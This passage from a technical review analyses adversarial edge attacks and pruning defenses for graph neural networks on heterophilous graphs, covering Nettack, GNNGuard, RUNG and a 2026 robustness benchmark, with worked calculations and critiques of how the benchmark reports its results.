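|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.804 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |
| Pubmed | 0.802 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Citeseer | 0.736 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 26.4% |
| FB100 | 0.531 | 112 | 50.0% | 100% | 46.9% |
| Snap Patents | 0.134 | 51 | 64.7% | 100% | 86.6% |

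All but one of these attacks added an edge; the exception was a single deletion on Cora.

In the three citation networks, every edge that Nettack added joined nodes of different classes, compared with about a fifth to a quarter of the genuine edges. These results match Theorem 1's prediction and help a defender.

The true labels are much less useful to a defender on the other two graphs. On FB100, attack edges joined different classes about as often as genuine edges did. On Snap Patents, 64.7% of attack edges joined different classes, compared with 86.6% of genuine edges, so deleting every edge between different classes would remove a larger share of the genuine edges than of the attack edges. The Snap sample is small, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone.

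The difference between the two sets of labels comes from the surrogate's mistakes. Nettack relies on what its surrogate computes, so if the surrogate wrongly places a node in a different class from the target, linking the two looks like a good attack even though they share a label. On clean test data, a GCN classified 83% of nodes correctly on Cora but only 54% on FB100 and 27% on Snap Patents. FB100 has two classes, so the 50% figure means that the surrogate misclassified exactly half of the partners that Nettack chose.

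Zhu and colleagues conclude that the theorems hold on real data if one defines heterophily by predicted labels. That is a fair description of how Nettack behaves, but the result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

Nettack's surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, which makes it very close to the model in the theorems. Nettack was therefore more likely than other attacks to behave as the theorems predict.

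The experiment also barely tested the surprising part of Theorem 2, that effective attacks can reduce heterophily. The h of FB100 is slightly above its chance level of 0.50, so Theorem 1 applies instead. Snap Patents is below its chance level, but its nodes have only about five neighbors on average. With five classes and a target of degree five, a heterophily-reducing attack requires an h below 0.067 at most, half the graph's actual h. At that actual h, the theorem's formula requires a target to have at least twelve neighbors, and a target with exactly twelve would need a partner with nearly 200. The experiment therefore confirmed only that attacks increase heterophily where the theorems predict they will.

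Nettack also chose partners with very few neighbors on these two graphs, almost always one or two and never more than five. Part of the reason is that a GCN gives less weight to neighbors with many links. A partner with two links after the attack has about four times the weight of one with 50. On a graph like Snap Patents, a partner with few neighbors also passes on a clearer signal of its own class, because fewer neighbors from other classes dilute it. Theorem 2 predicts heterophily-increasing attacks at any h when the partner has low degree. The high-degree case may rarely arise as long as low-degree nodes are available and an attacker is free to use them.

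### Rising homophily on Squirrel

Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, report a seemingly opposite result. They attacked heterophilous graphs with Metattack and Minmax, another untargeted attack, changing between 1% and 25% of the edges before training. On Squirrel, the attacks raised the homophily ratio but still did serious damage. The accuracy of GPR-GNN, a model designed to cope with heterophilous graphs, fell from 51.3% on the clean graph to 30.5% when Minmax changed 25% of the edges.

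They also compared attack edges with genuine edges on Chameleon, using the cosine similarity of the two nodes' own features. The two distributions were nearly the same, so a defense that scores edges this way would have had little to go on. (The features of the nodes' neighbors did separate them, which is the basis of the defense that Zhu, Ai and colleagues propose.)

These results don't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that attacks increase heterophily, because the homophily ratio can rise even when most attack edges join nodes of different classes. Squirrel starts with an h of 0.22, so adding edges raises the ratio whenever more than 22% of them join nodes of the same class. For example, if an attack adds 25% more edges and 35% of them join nodes of the same class, the ratio rises from 0.22 to about 0.25, although nearly two thirds of the added edges join different classes.

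Nettack produced that 35% share on Snap Patents. Adding all 51 of those edges at once would also have raised the graph's homophily ratio very slightly. If edges are counted by true labels, the two papers may therefore be describing the same pattern with different measures.

This still leaves the question of why attackers would choose same-class nodes more often than the graph itself does. There are three candidate explanations.

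Theorem 2 suggests degree as the explanation. Squirrel is far denser than the citation networks, with an average degree of about 83. With five classes and 83 neighbors at both ends, heterophily-reducing attacks work if h is below about 0.18. This limit is much closer to chance than those in the earlier example, but Squirrel's overall h is 0.22, above both the limit and chance. Taken literally, Theorem 1 applies to Squirrel and rules these attacks out. Degree can therefore be at most part of the explanation, and only if many nodes have a much lower share of same-class neighbors than the graph as a whole. This is quite possible, since h is an average over all edges.

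The type of attack also differs. Nettack changed one edge for one target on a trained model, while Metattack and Minmax changed thousands of edges at once, and the model then learned from the altered graph. The theorems cover neither multiple changes nor retraining. There is separate evidence that Nettack is a poor guide to attacks on Squirrel. When Ngo and colleagues let attackers change one edge per target after training, the results against an undefended GCN were:

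| Targets misclassified | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |

FGA changes the edge with the largest gradient, and PR-BCD searches random blocks of possible edges, which lets it handle large graphs. Both are about as strong as Nettack on Cora, but Nettack hardly works at all on Chameleon and Squirrel. These figures show that one-edge attacks on these two graphs can be very effective, but that Nettack doesn't find them. A conclusion about which edges effective attacks choose on such graphs should therefore rest on attacks that work there. The figures don't show whether FGA and PR-BCD link nodes of the same class.

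Surrogate error, the remaining candidate, has the most direct support because it accounts for the whole gap between true and predicted labels on FB100 and Snap Patents. It can also affect untargeted attacks. The attacker doesn't know most nodes' labels, so in the version Liu and colleagues describe, the attack loss uses the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph. If many of those predictions are wrong, an attack that links nodes with different predicted labels will often link nodes that share a true label.

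But error alone doesn't guarantee a rise in homophily. If the surrogate's predictions were unrelated to the true labels and the classes were equal in size, about 20% of added edges would join nodes of the same class, and Squirrel's ratio would fall very slightly. For the ratio to rise, the mistakes must be more common among pairs that share a label, as they were on Snap Patents. A simple test would be to count the attack edges on Squirrel by predicted labels, as Zhu and colleagues did for Nettack. Surrogate error would be the main explanation if nearly all of the edges joined different predicted classes. If many didn't, degree or the type of attack would have to matter more.

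### Where real graphs depart from the theorems

Real graphs break most of the assumptions behind the theorems, but some of these departures matter more than others.

The proof assumes that a new edge leaves the weights in the averages unchanged and affects only the target. But the edge also adds the target to the partner's average, where it makes up a third of the total if the partner previously had only one neighbor. I recalculated both averages in full for the example with five classes and a target of degree ten, assuming the two nodes have no neighbors in common. The smallest partner degree for a heterophily-reducing attack rises from 7 to 13, and at a partner degree of 20, the limit on h falls from 0.084 to about 0.047. The reversal still occurs, but in fewer cases than Theorem 2 suggests, at least for nodes of moderate degree. Theorem 1's conclusion about added edges still holds under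 the same correction for targets with two or more neighbors.

The theorems also assume that every node has the same h and that its neighbors from other classes are spread evenly over those classes. Real neighborhoods vary, and in some heterophilous graphs most edges connect particular pairs of classes. An attacker could then do damage by linking a target to a class it doesn't normally link to. Such an edge might replace a link to one different class with a link to another and leave h unchanged, so classifying the attack as homophilous or heterophilous would not explain why it is harmful.

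In the simplified setting, the GNN fits its training data perfectly on any graph where the class signal remains after averaging, but a real GCN classifies only about a quarter of the nodes in Snap Patents correctly. The theorems therefore describe an attacker with an accurate surrogate, and they are least reliable on the heterophilous graphs where surrogates tend to be inaccurate.

For pruning defenses, the most important assumption is that nodes in the same class have identical features. Under this assumption, two nodes have different features exactly when they have different labels, so a defender who compares features would catch every harmful added edge on a homophilous graph. Real features vary a great deal within a class and overlap between classes. By Theorem 1, an attacker on a homophilous graph has good reason to link the target to a node with a different label, but that node's features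 need not be dissimilar to the target's. Papers T and N4 in the earlier example belong to different subjects but share a word, so GCN-Jaccard with a threshold of 0 keeps the edge between them.

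## What is lost when dissimilar neighbors are cut off

Premise 2 is that deleting genuine edges between dissimilar nodes does little harm. On a heterophilous graph, the harm depends on how much a node's dissimilar neighbors reveal about its class. In some graphs, they reveal more than the node's own features do.

### A two-class calculation

Suppose a graph has two equally large classes and each node has a single feature. The feature has a mean of +m in the first class and −m in the second, with a standard deviation of s in both. A node in the first class has ten neighbors, nine of them from the second class, so h is 0.1. The average of its neighbors' features has a mean of

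(1 × m + 9 × (−m)) / 10 = −0.8m

A GNN can still use the neighbors' average despite its minus sign, because it can learn from its training labels that a negative average indicates the first class. The random deviations of ten neighbors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of s/√10, or about 0.32s. Its signal (the size of the mean divided by the standard deviation) is therefore about 2.5m/s, compared with m/s for the node's own feature. If m equals s, a classifier that uses only the node's own feature gets 16% of nodes wrong, while one that uses only the neighbors gets 0.6% wrong.

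For d neighbors, the signal of the average is |2h − 1| · √d · m/s. It is equally strong at h = 0.1 and h = 0.9, and it vanishes at h = 0.5, where equal numbers of neighbors from the two classes cancel out. Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023) analyze a model of this kind in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?* and call the low point the "mid-homophily pitfall".

The table gives error rates for ten neighbors and m = s. The fourth column shows the error with the best possible weighting of the node's own feature and the neighbor average. The last column shows the error with the best possible weighting after a defender who knows every label has deleted all edges between the classes.

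| h | Own feature only | Neighbors only | Own feature and all neighbors | Own feature and same-class neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 10% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 10% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even perfect deletion raises the error from 0.3% to 7.9% at h = 0.1. In this model, it raises the error whenever h is below 0.25, regardless of the number of neighbors. Above 0.25 it lowers the error, but it requires knowing the labels that the classifier is meant to predict.

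A real defender has to judge dissimilarity by features. Suppose the defender deletes every edge between nodes whose features have opposite signs, and the classifier then predicts a node's class from the sign of its remaining neighbors' average feature. Those neighbors' features all have the same sign as the node's own, so the average adds no information, and the error is 16% at every h. Pruning of this kind therefore increases the error most at the two extremes of h, where the neighbors were most informative, and not at all at h = 0.5, where they were uninformative.

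Pruning lowers clean accuracy noticeably even at h = 0.9, whereas GCN-Jaccard lost little on citation networks, probably because its threshold of 0 is very lenient. The sign rule is much stricter, and the single feature is much noisier than a list of words.

The underlying mechanism is well supported on homophilous graphs. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a GNN that gives extra weight to neighbors whose feature has the same sign as the node's own. In the limit, this weighting becomes the sign rule. The paper proves that the weighting helps when the features are reliable and the links are not, and that it can hurt in the opposite case. In that case, the weights depend on the node's own noisy feature, which adds an error that averaging over more neighbors can't remove. In experiments that added random noise to the features of Cora, Citeseer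 and Pubmed, a network that weights neighbors by similarity beat a GCN when the noise was slight but fell behind as the noise increased.

### Averaging a node with its neighbors

The calculation so far keeps the node out of its neighbors' average. A standard GCN includes it, through what the literature calls a self-loop. At h = 0.1, the node's own feature then pulls against the neighbors:

(m + m − 9m) / 11 = −0.64m

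With the self-loop, the average includes eleven values and its standard deviation is s/√11. When m equals s, the signal falls from 2.5 to about 2.1 and the error rises from 0.6% to 1.7%. At h = 0.9, the self-loop instead raises the signal to 2.7, because most of the node's neighbors have the same label as the node.

The damage is greater at intermediate homophily. At h = 0.5, the neighbors' contributions cancel out but still make up ten elevenths of the average, so the signal is only 0.3 and the error is 38%. Deleting all the edges would reduce the error to 16%. On a graph like this, a pruning defense can raise a GCN's clean accuracy because averaging over neighbors was diluting each node's own features.

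Shi, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, found that removing self-loops made a two-layer GCN more accurate on Chameleon and Squirrel. Subtracting some of the node's own numbers raised accuracy slightly further, from 75.8% to 76.3% on Chameleon and from 67.2% to 68.6% on Squirrel. These further gains are smaller than the variation between test splits, so they are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the model, in which subtracting the node's feature at h = 0.1 gives a signal of 2.7. A later section covers another remedy, processing the node's own features separately.

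### Informative and uninformative heterophily

Graphs with only two classes make heterophily look more useful than it often is, because a neighbor that isn't in one class must be in the other. With more classes, the usefulness of heterophily depends on which classes the edges connect.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) give the general condition in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*. A GCN can do well on a heterophilous graph if nodes of the same class have similar neighborhoods and those neighborhoods differ from the ones around other classes. When they added edges between classes to Cora in a fixed pattern, the GCN's accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they added more. For two classes, they also prove that averaging helps once a node's degree exceeds 1/(2h − 1)². At h = 0.1, two neighbors are enough. In FB100, where h is 0.531, a node would need about 260 neighbors,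 but the average is 77.

Both halves of the condition are necessary, and Luan and colleagues criticize earlier work for concentrating on the first. If blue and green nodes each have neighbors that are one third orange, one third yellow and one third green, then the neighbors are consistent within each class, but averaging over them makes the two classes indistinguishable.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks*, turn the condition into a number for each pair of classes. When all nodes have about the same degree d, averaging multiplies the signal that separates classes A and B by

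gain = √(d/2) · ‖p(A) − p(B)‖

Here p(A) lists the shares of a class-A node's neighbors that belong to each class, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance. In the two-class example the lists are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), and the gain is 2.5, as before. A gain above roughly 1 means the neighbor average separates the two classes better than the nodes' own features do. Wang and colleagues call a pattern good if this holds for every pair of classes, bad if it holds for none, and mixed otherwise.

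Under this formula, two graphs with the same h can have different gains. Suppose there are five classes, ten neighbors per node and no edges within a class, so that h is 0. If each node's neighbors are spread evenly over the other four classes, the gain is 0.8 for every pair of classes, and the neighbors' average distinguishes the classes less well than the node's own features do. If the classes instead form a ring and each node links equally to the two classes beside its own, the gain is between 1.6 and 2.2, depending on the pair. A defense that deleted every edge between classes would remove all the edges from both graphs, but the second would lose much more useful information.

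Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments on synthetic graphs with five classes and an average degree of 25. They varied the share of a node's neighbors that belonged to its own class, and made the share from one other specific class twice as large.

| Share from own class (h) | Share from the favored other class | GCN accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.36 | 59.9% | 71.1% |
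| 0.20 | 0.40 | 71.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 89.2% | 71.1% |

All three values of h are close to the chance level of 0.20, but the neighbors' value ranges from harmful to very helpful.

Heterophily can also be uninformative in networks where it matters most for security. Suppose fraudsters link only to customers, while 95% of customers' links lead to other customers. The fraudsters' neighborhoods are completely heterophilous, but customers' neighbors are also nearly all customers. With ten links per node, the gain is only about 0.16. Cutting a fraudster's links would then do little harm to a GNN that relies on averages, though it could still harm a model that uses the links in other ways.

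A further complication is that nodes in the same class don't all have the same mix of neighbors. Wang and colleagues show that this variation acts like a reduction in degree:

effective degree = d / (1 + d · γ²δ² / 2σ²)

γ is the distance between the classes' mean features, σ is the standard deviation of the features, and δ is the standard deviation of the neighbor shares from node to node. If γ is 2σ and δ is 0.1, ten neighbors are worth about eight and a hundred are worth only 33. However many neighbors a node has, they are never worth more than 50. Informative heterophily therefore requires a pattern that most nodes in a class actually follow.

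For real graphs, the next table combines Wang and colleagues' gains and accuracies with Luan and colleagues' calculations of a second measure, label informativeness. Platonov and colleagues proposed this measure, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about a node's label that one neighbor's label removes. It is 0 if the neighbor's label gives no information about the node's label and 1 if it fully determines the node's label. In the two-class example, it is 0.53 at both h = 0.1 and h = 0.9, and 0 at h = 0.5.

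| Graph | h | Label informativeness | Smallest and largest gain | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 0.590 | 1.42, 1.78 | 77.7% | 90.0% |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 0.048 | 0.22, 1.42 | 54.3% | 70.3% |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.08, 0.41 | 36.6% | 60.7% |
| Actor | 0.22 | 0.0002 | 0.01, 0.04 | 35.0% | 30.3% |
| Snap Patents | 0.07 | – | 0.22, 1.48 | 31.5% | 34.4% |

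The difference between the last two columns is a rough estimate of what a defender would lose by deleting every edge. It is 16 percentage points on Chameleon and 24 on Squirrel, while on Actor the defender would gain nearly five. These three graphs have almost the same h, so a defender cannot predict the effect of deleting edges from h alone.

The gain does better than h because it correctly singles out Actor, but it is far from precise. Squirrel's gains are all well below 1, so the GCN should have done worse than the MLP there, but it did better. Wang and colleagues lower the cutoff to around 0.2 for real data, arguing that real features and links are correlated. That explanation is reasonable, but adjusting the cutoff this way weakens the test of the theory. The duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel may also have inflated the GCN's advantage.

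Dissimilar neighbors may also be useful in ways these measures don't capture. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compares a GNN that sums the values of a node's neighbors with one that averages them. On four Facebook networks with an h of about 0.5, summing was 7% to 10% more accurate, although label informativeness was close to 0. A sum reflects how many neighbors a node has, so the count may be informative, and pruning would change it. So the claim that pruning is harmless at h = 0.5 is safe only for models that average.

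### When no threshold works

The harm also depends on how many genuine edges a defense deletes. Keeping that number small depends on attack edges having lower similarity scores than genuine ones.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 genuine edges and an attacker adds 50. A pruning defense deletes every edge whose score is below some threshold. If genuine and attack edges have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that deletes 30% of the attack edges also deletes 30% of the genuine ones. The table compares this with a case in which both distributions are bell-shaped and the attack edges score two standard deviations lower on average.

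| Attack edges deleted (true deletions, of 50) | Genuine edges deleted (false deletions, of 1,000): same distribution | Genuine edges deleted: attack edges score lower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 |
| 15 | 300 | 6 |
| 25 | 500 | 23 |
| 45 | 900 | 236 |

In the middle column there are 20 false deletions for every true one at every threshold. Attack edges make up 4.8% of the graph's edges both before and after pruning, so pruning is no better than deleting edges at random. Random deletion is worse than doing nothing if the genuine neighbors are informative. Suppose an attacker adds two same-class neighbors to the node in the two-class example, so that it has three neighbors from its own class and nine from the other. The neighbor average has an error of about 4%. Deleting half of the neighbors at random leaves the expected mix unchanged but raises the error to at least 11%, because fewer neighbors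 remain to average out the noise.

The last column shows the situation that pruning defenses were built for. *EdgePruner* (2023), for instance, reports that attack edges had a lower average cosine similarity than clean ones, and uses this to help choose which edges to delete. But the two groups still overlap, and genuine edges are far more numerous, so catching 90% of the attack edges means also deleting 236 genuine ones, which may be worthwhile on a homophilous graph.

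The distributions can become alike for two reasons. Genuine neighbors may be as dissimilar as the nodes an attacker would choose, which is roughly what Zhu, Ai and colleagues measured on Chameleon. Noise in the features can also make the distributions alike, and this can make a threshold ineffective even on a homophilous graph where every attack edge joins different classes. In the two-class model, the sign rule deletes 73% of edges between classes and 27% of edges within them when m = s, but 52% and 48% when m is a quarter of s.

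A more sophisticated score may not solve the second problem. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) proves, for a two-class model of this type, that when the class means are too close together, no way of weighting edges by the features of the nodes they connect can distinguish edges within a class from edges between classes. A defender then needs another source of information about the edges, and it must be reliable. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (2022) finds that noisy edge features bring no improvement over plain averaging in achieving perfect classification.

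The order of the scores can even reverse, as it did on Snap Patents, where Nettack's edges joined different classes less often than the genuine edges did. If a graph had 1,000 genuine edges and 50 such attack edges, deleting every edge between classes would leave about 134 genuine edges and 18 attack edges, raising the attack's share of the edges from 4.8% to about 12%.

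## Tests of pruning defenses on heterophilous graphs

If dissimilar neighbors are informative, a defense that deletes the edges to them should make a GNN less accurate. The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 runs the same defenses on homophilous and heterophilous graphs, so it should show this loss of accuracy. But its measure of robustness doesn't distinguish a successful defense from one that deletes every edge. On Chameleon, no attack changed any prediction of the model protected by GNNGuard, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge.

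### How the benchmark works

The benchmark covers seven attacks, nine defenses (including GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard) and four undefended GNNs. Three of the attacks, Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD, came up earlier. PGD also follows the gradients of a surrogate, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack narrows the search to nodes that occupy certain positions in the local pattern of links. L¹D-RND is a naive baseline that uses no surrogate. The six graphs are Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Chameleon, Squirrel and OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers.

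Each test has five steps:

1. Divide the nodes at random, with 10% for training, 10% for choosing the model's settings and 80% for testing.
2. Choose the settings that give the best accuracy on the clean graph.
3. Train the model and select 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly. Ten have the most edges, ten have the fewest, ten are the most confidently classified, ten are the least confidently classified, and ten are random.
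4. Attack each target with a budget of one to five changes, and check whether the trained model now misclassifies it (evasion).
5. Retrain the model on the altered graph and check again (poisoning).

Most figures are based on 750 attacked targets, across five random divisions with three runs on each. The whole benchmark took 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of them to choose settings. The result is a misclassification rate, the share of targets the model gets wrong after the attack.

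This design is more careful than most earlier ones, which often used fixed settings and few high-degree targets. But some of the results that matter most for pruning are missing. GCN-Jaccard has no results on the heterophilous graphs because of an error in its code, so GNNGuard is the only one of the two pruning rules with results there. On OGB-arXiv, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit, so the benchmark has no results for defenses on large graphs.

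GNNGuard was the best defense on the three smaller citation networks. When an attacker changed one edge, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.01% of targets in evasion and 5.92% in poisoning. An undefended GCN on Cora misclassified 27% in evasion, averaged over the same seven attacks. With five changes, GNNGuard's average over both settings rose to 17.61%. Zhang and Zitnik found that GNNGuard barely changes clean accuracy on such graphs, which suggests that it doesn't achieve this robustness by discarding the graph.

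### Zero misclassification on Chameleon

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 0.00% under all seven attacks, at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues explain that the defense had pruned all the edges.

The zero then follows from the definition of the measure. Let f(A, X) be the model's predictions for a graph with edges A and features X. If the model deletes every edge, f depends only on X. An attacker who changes A to A′ but leaves X alone therefore can't change the predictions, so f(A′, X) = f(A, X). Every target was classified correctly before the attack and so remains correctly classified after it.

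The argument holds even for an inaccurate model. Suppose a model assigns every node in Chameleon to the same class. If the five classes are about equal in size, it correctly classifies about 360 of the roughly 1,820 test nodes, which is more than enough to supply 50 targets. Changing the edges doesn't alter its predictions, so it also scores 0.00%.

The benchmark doesn't show how much accuracy the defender lost, because its result tables give misclassification rates but not clean accuracy, and none of its models is an MLP. A GCN without edges is in effect an MLP, so GNNGuard may have lost roughly 16 percentage points, the gap between the GCN (70.3%) and the MLP (54.3%) in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

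Discarding the graph can still be the better choice under a strong enough attack. On Chameleon, an attack has to flip about 23% of the GCN's correct predictions to reduce its accuracy to the MLP's. FGA flipped 62% of the benchmark's targets with one edge. If it succeeded at the same rate across all the nodes the GCN had classified correctly, accuracy would fall from 70.3% to about 26%, and the MLP would be much better. On Squirrel, where the MLP is much weaker, the attack would have to flip about 40%. These estimates are rough because the accuracies and attack rates come from different experiments and the 50 targets are not a random sample. In either case, a defender who wants to ignore the edges can train an MLP and doesn't need a pruning defense.

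The zero also applies only to attacks on edges. Ngo and colleagues ran feature attacks on undefended models on the citation networks, and the attacks succeeded against 94.85% of low-degree nodes but only 11.92% of high-degree nodes, probably because averaging over many neighbors dilutes a change to a node's own features. Deleting every edge removes this protection, so a model that no edge attack can affect may be easier to attack through node features.

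### GNNGuard on Squirrel

Squirrel contains the same kind of Wikipedia data as Chameleon, but GNNGuard performed very differently on it. With one changed edge, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 31.36% of targets. Ngo and colleagues plausibly conclude that GNNGuard is fragile under heterophily, but the detailed figures are hard to explain as the effect of an attack.

L¹D-RND caused the same rate, 35.73%, with one edge as with five. FGA, which chooses edges differently, also caused 35.73% with one, two or three edges, and slightly less with five. An effective attack should do more damage with a larger budget. GNNGuard's average over the seven attacks was the same in evasion and poisoning, although poisoning involves retraining the model.

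One possible explanation is that the code handled any altered graph differently from the original, so some predictions changed no matter which edges the attacker chose. Running the same procedure with an attack budget of zero would test this. If GNNGuard still misclassified about a third of the targets, the attacks would not be the cause.

The Squirrel result is therefore weak evidence about pruning, and the Chameleon result shows only that GNNGuard discarded the graph. Better evidence that GNNGuard can fail on graphs that aren't homophilous comes from FB100, where Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that its accuracy fell from 67.22% to 0.56% under attack.

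### Two readings of the same figures

The benchmark's main text and appendix give opposite conclusions about defenses on heterophilous graphs. According to the main text, defenses are more effective on these graphs because average misclassification rates are lower: 16.08% with one change and 23.33% with five, compared with 20.11% and 40.82% on homophilous graphs. According to the appendix, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard "collapse under heterophily", and several other defenses deteriorate.

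The appendix reaches part of this conclusion by misreading its results. Its summary tables report "average success rates" and say that higher is better, but the numbers are averages of the misclassification rates in the rest of the paper, so lower is better for a defense. For example, the misclassification rates for the seven attacks on a defense called RUNG on Squirrel average 1.66%, and the summary table gives RUNG a "success rate" of 1.65%. The appendix describes a fall from 19.05% to 3.33% for the defense GRAND as a sharp deterioration, although it means that the attacks changed fewer predictions. It also describes the defense GARNET as improving when its rate rose from 19.47% to 24.02%, which means that the attacks changed more predictions.

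The table below gives misclassification rates when one edge is changed, averaged over the seven attacks. GARNET builds a new graph from the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix and then prunes that graph. NoisyGNN adds random noise inside the network.

| Misclassified targets (%) | Cora, evasion | Chameleon, evasion | Chameleon, poisoning | Squirrel, evasion | Squirrel, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
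| GCN, no defense | 26.7 | 36.9 | 43.8 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 13.7 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 21.9 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 57.4 | 61.8 |

The main text is right about the direction of the numbers, but its comparison at one changed edge depends on which defenses are averaged. Its figures of 20.11% and 16.08% match the summary tables only without NoisyGNN, which did worse than an undefended GCN on both heterophilous graphs. With NoisyGNN included, the averages are 20.5% on homophilous graphs and 20.8% on heterophilous ones, so the advantage disappears. Excluding GNNGuard's two zeros on Chameleon raises the heterophilous average to 22.2%.

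The results for undefended models also conflict with the main text's explanation that heterophilous graphs are more resistant to edge changes. With one edge changed, these models misclassified 33.96% of targets on heterophilous graphs and 27.78% on homophilous ones. With five edges changed, the order reversed, with 46.86% misclassified on heterophilous graphs and 52.21% on homophilous ones.

The most defensible conclusion is that the effect of heterophily differs greatly between defenses. The appendix is right that GNNGuard failed as a pruning defense on Chameleon, but the failure shows in the edges it deleted, not in the misclassification rate. The appendix's claim about GCN-Jaccard may well be true, but the benchmark doesn't support it because it didn't test GCN-Jaccard on either heterophilous graph.

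### RUNG and GRAND

RUNG had the lowest evasion rates on the two heterophilous graphs apart from GNNGuard's zero, and Ngo and colleagues call it the best defense there. It is itself a kind of pruning defense. At each layer, RUNG adjusts the nodes' lists of numbers so that linked nodes become more alike, but it limits the influence of edges whose ends differ a great deal. For an edge with a difference of y between its ends and a threshold γ, the penalty for disagreement is

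y − y²/(2γ) if y is less than γ, and γ/2 otherwise

The edge pulls its two ends together with a strength equal to the slope of this penalty, 1 − y/γ, which falls to zero at the threshold. If γ is 2, an edge with a difference of 0.5 pulls at 75% of full strength, one with a difference of 1.5 pulls at 25%, and one with a difference of 2 or more has no effect. In simpler robust methods, every edge pulls with the same strength however large the difference, so several attack edges together can still shift a node a long way.

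RUNG's design assumes that harmful edges join dissimilar nodes, so its success on heterophilous graphs is surprising. RUNG may distinguish useful edges from harmful ones better than GNNGuard does, perhaps because it compares nodes after adjusting their values. Or it may ignore most genuine edges too, in which case its low rates are a less extreme case of the same effect that gives GNNGuard a rate of zero.

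RUNG's misclassification rate rose from 1.65% under evasion to 13.63% under poisoning on Squirrel, and from 1.27% to 12.32% on Chameleon. Edges probably influence RUNG's predictions, because retraining alone changed none of GNNGuard's predictions on Chameleon, where edges had no influence on GNNGuard. But these results don't show how many edges RUNG uses or how accurate it is. Its clean accuracy and the share of edges beyond the threshold would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

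RUNG was not the best defense against poisoning, where GRAND had lower rates on both graphs. The main text's statement that RUNG reduces most attacks to about 2% is true only for evasion.

During training, GRAND repeatedly removes the features of a random half of the nodes, spreads the remaining features along the edges for several steps, and trains the model to make the same prediction each time. It doesn't compare linked nodes. Its misclassification rate under evasion attacks fell from 19.05% on homophilous graphs to 3.33% on heterophilous ones, and under poisoning attacks from 21.63% to 7.17%.

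GRAND's result, like RUNG's, has a favorable and an unfavorable explanation. Training on many incomplete versions of the graph may have kept the model from depending on any single edge. But GRAND could spread features over two, four or eight steps in the benchmark, and the average node in Squirrel has about 83 neighbors. Even two steps may reach a large part of the graph, and averaging over so many nodes gives one added edge almost no effect. It also makes different nodes look alike, which would lower clean accuracy. The misclassification rates fit both explanations.

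These defenses are also hard to compare because each model has its own targets. A node can be a target only if the model being tested classifies it correctly, so a less accurate model may be tested on easier nodes. Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly and an attack flips 25 of them, while model B classifies only the 50 easiest nodes correctly and the attack flips 5. Model A's misclassification rate is 31% and model B's is 10%, but after the attack A still classifies 55 nodes correctly and B only 45. The benchmark includes some low-confidence targets for every model, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

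### Weak attacks and apparent robustness

A defense can also look robust because the attack is weak. The benchmark ranks the seven attacks on undefended models from 1 (most damaging) to 7. On average, the ranks changed as follows:

| Attack | Homophilous graphs | Heterophilous graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack went from the strongest attack to one of the weakest, and the naive baseline went from last to near the top. The true changes may differ somewhat from those in the paper's text, but the reversal is also clear in its detailed tables, where the ranks on the heterophilous graphs average 6.98 for Nettack, which is almost always last, and 3.14 for L¹D-RND.

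L¹D-RND is extremely simple. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it takes a random sample of nodes that are not yet linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most edges. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbors and cuts the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. It never estimates whether a change will mislead the model. But against an undefended GCN on Squirrel, it did far more damage than Nettack:

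| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| L¹D-RND | 24.9% | 64.5% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

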